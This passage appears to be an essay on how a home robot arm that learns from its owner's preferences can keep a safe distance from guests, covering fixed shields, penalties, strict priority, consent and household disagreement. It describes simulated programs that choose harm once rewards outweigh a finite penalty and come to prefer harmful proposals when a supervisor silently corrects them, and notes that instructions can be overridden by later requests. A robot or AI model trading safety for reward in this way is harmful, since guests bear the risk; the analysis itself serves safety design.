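SARA shield uses a fixed limit, so the owner can't have both things she wants. If the arm moves twice as fast and brakes equally hard, it travels 20 cm instead of 5 while stopping, and the guest can move 40 cm instead of 20 in that time. The arm then has to brake at 93 cm, so a faster pass must also be wider.

With approved modes, engineers do this calculation in advance, and the owner's answers can get her the fastest preset but nothing faster. This is safe only if every preset stays within the limit. The presets in Text2Interaction also changed how fast the arm could be moving when it touched someone.

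An adjustable margin, like the one on the four-legged robot, seems harmless in ordinary use because the mug comes within 12 cm of the guest only if they lean in at full speed while the camera overestimates the distance.

An adjustable limit lets the mug get nearly as close to someone as too small a margin would, but the problem is harder to notice. If the margin is too small, the robot's log at least records that the mug came within 30 cm of someone. Once the limit has shrunk to 10 cm, the log records no shield failure when the mug passes 10 to 30 cm away.

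### How much preference outweighs a penalty

Suppose the arm scores each delivery by the owner's estimated utility, minus a penalty if the mug passes within 30 cm of the guest. It estimates utility with the Bradley–Terry formula, with c = 1. At first it assumes that the close pass and the wide one are about equally good, with a standard deviation of 10 for the difference. The owner then picks the close pass every time. With each answer, the most probable difference in utility grows, and eventually it exceeds the penalty:

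| Penalty | Answer after which the arm prefers the close pass |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8th |
| 7 | 77th |
| 9 | 730th |
| 20 | about the 97 millionth |

The owner's taste never changes. The arm only becomes more certain that the difference is large.

A penalty of 20 would therefore be large enough for any realistic number of answers, but the benefit of a close pass can also grow, as it did when a stool blocked the arm's way. If every second saved earns a point, a close pass that saves 17 minutes outweighs even a penalty of 1,000.

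*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) works out the same effect in a small simulated world. A program can bring a thirsty person water for a reward of 3, or continue with its own task and let the person go thirsty. If neglect carries a penalty, the program chooses its own task once that task's reward exceeds 3 plus the penalty. The threshold is 13 for a penalty of 10 and 1,003 for a penalty of 1,000. Shrinking the value of the harmful choice also fails to rule out harm. Even if the program counts only 1% of that value, it chooses harm when a one-time reward exceeds 3,391.

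A finite penalty works only if the rewards have a ceiling. Balogh proves that if the program assigns every choice a value between −M and M, a penalty above 2M always outweighs the difference in value between any two choices. An engineer could therefore limit the utility of any delivery to between −10 and 10 and set the penalty at 21.

Without such a cap, the right weight is hard to find. Lin and Brown tried ten weights for combining a learned reward with a task reward, and the robots often did well at either the task or safety, but not both. In one *LexiSafe* (2026) experiment with separate costs for crashes and speed, a weighted sum produced no satisfactory policy at any crash weight tested.

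### Strict priority

Under strict priority, the robot compares two choices on safety first and considers preference only if they are equally safe. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes each choice with two numbers, the probability of avoiding disaster and the expected utility if nothing goes wrong. The robot would then choose a delivery with a 99.99% chance of not scalding anyone over one with a 99.98% chance, however much the owner prefers the riskier one.

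Taken literally, strict priority for safety would mean that preferences almost never affect the robot's choice, because two deliveries rarely carry exactly the same risk. It would also favor leaving the mug on the counter over delivering it. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict priority suits only goals that nobody would trade against each other, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

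A hard limit is a more practical form of strict priority, because the robot can treat every movement that meets the limit as safe enough and choose among them by preference. Balogh's simulated program follows such a rule. It rules out every choice below a cutoff, then picks the one it ranks highest from the rest. If no choice passes, it may take only the least harmful one. Balogh proves that if the permitted choices keep their own values, and those values can be of any size, only excluding the others completely is certain to work.

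The check also has to consider later steps. In one situation in Balogh's world, the available water is poisoned and the person must drink within two steps. If the program uses one step for its own task, nobody is harmed yet, but it no longer has time to replace the water, and every remaining choice does harm. The kitchen arm could make a similar mistake by entering a gap between the chair and the wall, where it would be trapped if the guest leaned back.

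### What strict priority costs

A robot that must never cross a safety limit sometimes can't move at all. *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a mobile robot whose shield drew a circle around every obstacle point its laser detected. In a narrow passage, the circles closed every gap and the robot got stuck. When the researchers replaced the circles with an ellipse fitted to the robot's body, it drove through safely. The limit's shape had been too crude, so engineers could fix the problem without relaxing the safety requirement. But a galley kitchen one meter wide may have no path that leaves 58 cm of clearance, however accurately the limit is shaped.

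Stopping can also cause harm. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilted the water by 22 degrees and spilled it. When the controller accounted for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and tilted the water by 5 degrees. A guest moving at 1 meter per second covers 14 cm in the extra 0.14 seconds, so a limit that protects against both collisions and scalds has to take effect earlier, which makes the robot stop more often.

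People who find a safeguard annoying look for ways around it. In *Somatic Safety* (2025), dancers guided robot arms by hand, and an arm locked whenever the movement exceeded the manufacturer's presets. The dancers wiggled the arms back and forth to find the point where the arms froze, but never fully succeeded. In a survey of 200 table saw owners commissioned by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission and described in CPSC (2016), 31% said they often or always removed the blade guard, and experienced users removed it more often than beginners. The sample wasn't representative, and 80% said some circumstances require removing the guard.

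Factories have the same problem. In an older German survey reported by DGUV, the association of the country's statutory accident insurers, about 1,000 experts estimated that people had tampered with the safeguards on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, permanently or temporarily. In *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, Hofmann (2022) blames most tampering on safeguards that make the work harder, and argues that a machine should count as unsafe if it gives people a strong incentive to tamper.

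A stricter limit can therefore protect fewer people. Suppose a strict limit would prevent 99% of scalds when left on, but 31% of owners switch it off, as with the saw guards. A looser limit would prevent 90%, and only 5% of owners switch it off. Across all homes, the strict limit prevents about 68% of scalds and the looser one more than 85%. This is a good reason for engineers to choose a limit that owners will tolerate, but it doesn't justify letting each owner's robot arm learn its own limit.

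The same limit may also not suit every user. A distance of 30 cm may be generous for an adult who sits still but too small for a toddler who grabs at the mug. It would also stop the robot from helping a woman who can't lift her arms and needs it to bring the mug to her lips. *User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) argues that safety controllers should adapt to each user's beliefs and preferences about safe behavior, partly because novices will otherwise not adopt assistive robots.

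### May preferences only tighten a limit?

One compromise is to let preferences tighten a limit but never loosen it. If the guest wants the mug to stay 80 cm away, that limit applies at once. If the owner wants it to pass at 20 cm, the engineers' 30 cm limit still applies. The argument for this rule has three premises, and each faces a serious objection.

If a robot scalds someone once in 10,000 deliveries, most owners will never see it happen. An owner who sees no scalds in 1,000 deliveries, nearly a year's worth, can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which would still allow about three scalds a year.

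The owner can correct the robot's mistakes about what it sees without changing the safety limit. This matters because the best objection to the limit is that she sees things the engineers can't. If the camera mistakes a coat on the chair for a person, the arm will make a pointless detour every day. She can tell the arm that the object is a coat, and the 30 cm limit around people stays in force. The arm should still check, for example by watching whether the object moves, since she might say the same about a guest who is in the way. Tsai and colleagues propose a similar principle, that a safety requirement stays active until someone with the authority changes it or physical evidence shows that it no longer applies.

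This premise also doesn't prevent the manufacturer from loosening a limit. Millions of recorded deliveries could show that 25 cm is enough, which no single household could learn from its own experience.

Letting a robot pass closer to people saves the owner time, but guests bear most of the risk without having consented to it, and small children are unable to consent.

A guest can't tell that a robot arm has learned from its owner to keep a smaller distance from people. To consent to the risk, she would at least have to know this and have a practical way to refuse. Hosts also expose guests to small risks without asking, for instance when they carry a full teapot past someone's shoulder, but a guest can see the host coming, knows roughly how careful people are and can say "watch out".

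The objection is much stronger when the owner is the only person at risk. Suppose a woman with paralyzed arms lives alone and wants the robot to hold her coffee to her lips so that she doesn't have to wait for a caregiver. She knows the coffee may scald her. Other adults climb mountains and cook with hot oil, and disability advocates call the right to make such choices "dignity of risk." A rule that never lets her accept a risk to herself would treat her as less competent than her neighbors. It also may not make her safer, since a caregiver can spill coffee too.

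Refusing her would be wrong, but the arm shouldn't infer her consent from a series of comparisons. The manufacturer could offer a drinking mode that she deliberately chooses after learning what can go wrong. Engineers would design it for contact, with a lidded cup, cooler coffee and a very low speed near her face. The mode would apply only to her and end when someone else came within reach. It should keep strict limits on anything that could hurt her without her feeling it, such as pressure on numb skin.

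The manufacturer also cannot assume that all users of such a mode want the same thing. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) compared how different age groups responded to errors by robots that give physical help. The older adults, none of whom had experience with robots, were more likely to judge a feeding robot on things like cost, ethics and acceptability than on how well it fed them.

**A user's liking for a robot's behavior is not evidence that the behavior is safe.** In *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024), some participants felt more comfortable beside a robot that adapted to them because it was quieter. One felt safer because the adaptation suggested that the programmer had thought about safety. Neither reason shows how hard the robot would hit someone.

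Safe behavior can be unpopular. In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026), a robot that slowed down while avoiding a person seemed more hesitant, fragile, weak and rough than one that didn't. An owner who uses those impressions to compare two deliveries will teach her robot arm not to slow down near people.

People usually dislike robots that come close at high speed, and both speed and closeness increase the danger. People's comfort therefore carries some information about risk, but experiments are needed to determine how much.

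### How well people judge a robot's risk

Many people follow robots that they have reason to doubt. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) studied how people respond when a family healthcare robot contradicts their memory. Many who suspected a malfunction or outside interference were still likely to follow its recommendation, whether it communicated with high or low transparency. In the experiment in *Perception is Only Real When Shared* (2022), people playing a game could take a visible brick of the highest possible value. When a robot pointed to a hidden brick, they took that one instead in about 30% of cases, though some may only have wanted to be polite.

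People do notice an error when they can see the evidence. In *Trust in the Danger Zone*, also from 2022, participants rated their trust in a robot that assessed threats. Trust was about 4 out of 5 when the robot's judgment matched the visible danger and about 2.5 when it didn't. The owner of the kitchen arm would probably object if it called a puddle of coffee harmless, but she would have no visible sign that a safety margin was too small.

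Experience with a robot changes trust in inconsistent ways. *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, a 2025 study of a wearable gripping robot, found that average trust rose from 69% to 86% the first time people used it, with every participant's score increasing, then fell after the robot made errors. *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, also from 2025, found that trust fell after a series of error-free trials and rose after people experienced the robot's failures, which surprised the researchers. An owner's growing trust is therefore a poor reason to let the arm come closer.

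Studies of speed and distance show more regular patterns. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, had 32 volunteers walk toward a wheeled robot in a hallway. Average comfort was 4.0 out of 5 when the robot drove at 1.4 meters per second and 3.6 at twice that speed. Comfort was lowest when the robot came within about half a meter.

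*Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* (2026) analyzed recordings of robots in crowds. In one dataset, for each additional meter per second of robot speed, pedestrians kept about 39 cm more distance when the crowd was thin, but only 20 cm more when it was dense. At the same speed, the robot would hit someone just as hard in a dense crowd. People probably accepted the smaller distance because they had less room, and a family in a small kitchen might do the same.

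In *CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2026), 41 seated people clicked a mouse to stop a small humanoid that walked toward them at 0.4 meters per second. The distance at which 80% of people had not yet stopped it ranged from 0.88 to 1.47 meters, depending on the position of its arms. When its arms were stretched 45 cm forward, people stopped it only 31 to 36 cm farther away than when its arms were down, so its nearest part came roughly 9 to 14 cm closer to them. Gao and colleagues use these distances as a guide to when people will intervene, and keep physical safety as a separate hard constraint.

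Most of these people were meeting the robot for the first time, but owners live with theirs for years. The evidence on whether people grow more comfortable with robots over time is mixed, and little of it concerns robots that could hurt anyone. Jafari and colleagues found no change in comfort over five encounters. In *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline*, a 2023 trial, some participants were uncomfortable at first but came to like the robots in their homes. In another 2023 study, *Say what you want, I'm not listening!*, 14 people aged 66 to 88 spent 48 hours with a conversational robot. Their anxiety about robots fell slightly, but their discomfort rose by 1.4 points on a seven-point scale.

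Research outside robotics raises a concern about longer periods. The 2021 review *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* reports that as people get used to a hazard and feel more in control, they can become more tolerant of the risk and less aware of it. The experienced saw owners fit this pattern, since they removed their guards more often, though they may just have done more jobs that required removing them. If robot owners react similarly, their answers will shift toward closer passes over the years even if the arm becomes no safer.

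These experiments support tightening a limit when people are uncomfortable, since their reactions to speed and distance usually indicate which direction is safer, but not loosening one when people are comfortable.

### When people in the home disagree

The owner answers the arm's questions every day, while a guest may answer a few in an afternoon. If the owner gives 200 answers that point to a distance of 30 cm and the guest gives five that point to 90 cm, the average is 31.5 cm. Lin and Brown prove more generally that once one person's share of the answers passes a certain threshold, a reward model trained on everyone's answers ranks every pair of runs exactly as that person does.

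It makes more sense to apply each person's preferred distance only around that person. The robot can then come within 30 cm of the owner while staying 90 cm from the guest. Anyone may ask for more room around themselves, but nobody can reduce someone else's. Parents can ask for more room for a small child, but they can't reduce the child's distance below the engineers' limit.

A household also has to decide who may set rules that affect everyone. Tsai and colleagues suggest that a robot should store each protection separately from its current task, along with who set it and who may change it. A homeowner could then ban the robot from a room, and if a guest asked it to fetch something from there, the robot would decline and keep the ban in place. Adding the ban to the robot's text instructions would not be enough, because current robot models don't protect such text from being overridden by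 later requests.

If anyone can tighten a limit, anyone can also obstruct the robot. A teenager who demands three meters of space in a small kitchen can prevent every delivery. Usually someone just has to fetch the coffee, a much smaller harm than a scald. Blocked deliveries are a bigger problem for a resident who depends on the robot to eat or drink. That resident needs a route or a time of day that other people can't block just because they dislike the machine, as long as the engineers' limit protects those other people.

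A polite guest may say she is fine while leaning away from the robot's arm. Gu and colleagues warn that designers often neglect the possibility that people misstate safety signals. For anyone it doesn't know, the arm could start with a wide default distance, such as 1.5 meters, the upper end of the range in the humanoid study, and let the guest reduce it. Reducing the default doesn't break the rule against loosening, because the engineers' limit still applies.

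### Comparing only what the shield allows

A shield protects the guest during training but also limits what the owner can judge. Suppose her favorite distance is 50 cm, and she would hate a pass at 20. The fixed limit keeps every real pass at 58 cm or more. She compares 60 cm with 80, 80 with 100 and 60 with 100, and picks the closer pass each time. If the arm models utility as a weight times the distance, it infers that closer is always better and predicts that she would like 20 cm more than any distance she has seen. More real comparisons can't correct this, because the shield blocks every pass closer than her favorite.

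The arm will then keep proposing passes that the shield has to stop. A manufacturer that looks at the estimates from thousands of homes may also infer strong demand for a looser limit when few owners want one.

Replacing a bad action without signaling this to the learner can have a similar effect. In one version of Balogh's simulated upbringing, a supervisor carried out the right action whenever the program proposed a harmful one. The program still received its rewards, and it then always preferred the harmful proposal. When the supervisor instead ended the attempt without a reward, the program never preferred harm. Combining the two approaches, so that the supervisor carried out the right action but the program received no reward for its proposal, protected the person and still taught the program.

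The owner also needs to know when the shield acts. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), a person remotely controlled a humanoid robot in front of electrical switches while a shield kept the robot away from the wrong switch. The shield changed about 8% of the commands in one arrangement and 27% in another, partly because the operator deliberately moved toward the wrong switch in every attempt. The operator's headset showed whether the robot was paused, following commands unchanged, or being corrected by the shield.

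A light on the kitchen arm could do the same for its owner. If she disliked a delivery, she could then say whether the path or the interruptions bothered her. Gu and colleagues point out that people's feedback can depend on the robot's current policy, so the arm should also collect new answers after its behavior changes.

A simulation, unlike a light, can show her the passes that the shield rules out. The arm could ask her to compare clips of passes at 20, 50 and 60 cm and use her answers only to improve its estimate of her utility, never to change the limit. Clips are a weak guide to how a pass would feel, but they might show that she dislikes 20 cm. The gap between her preference and the limit would then be 8 cm instead of 38 cm.
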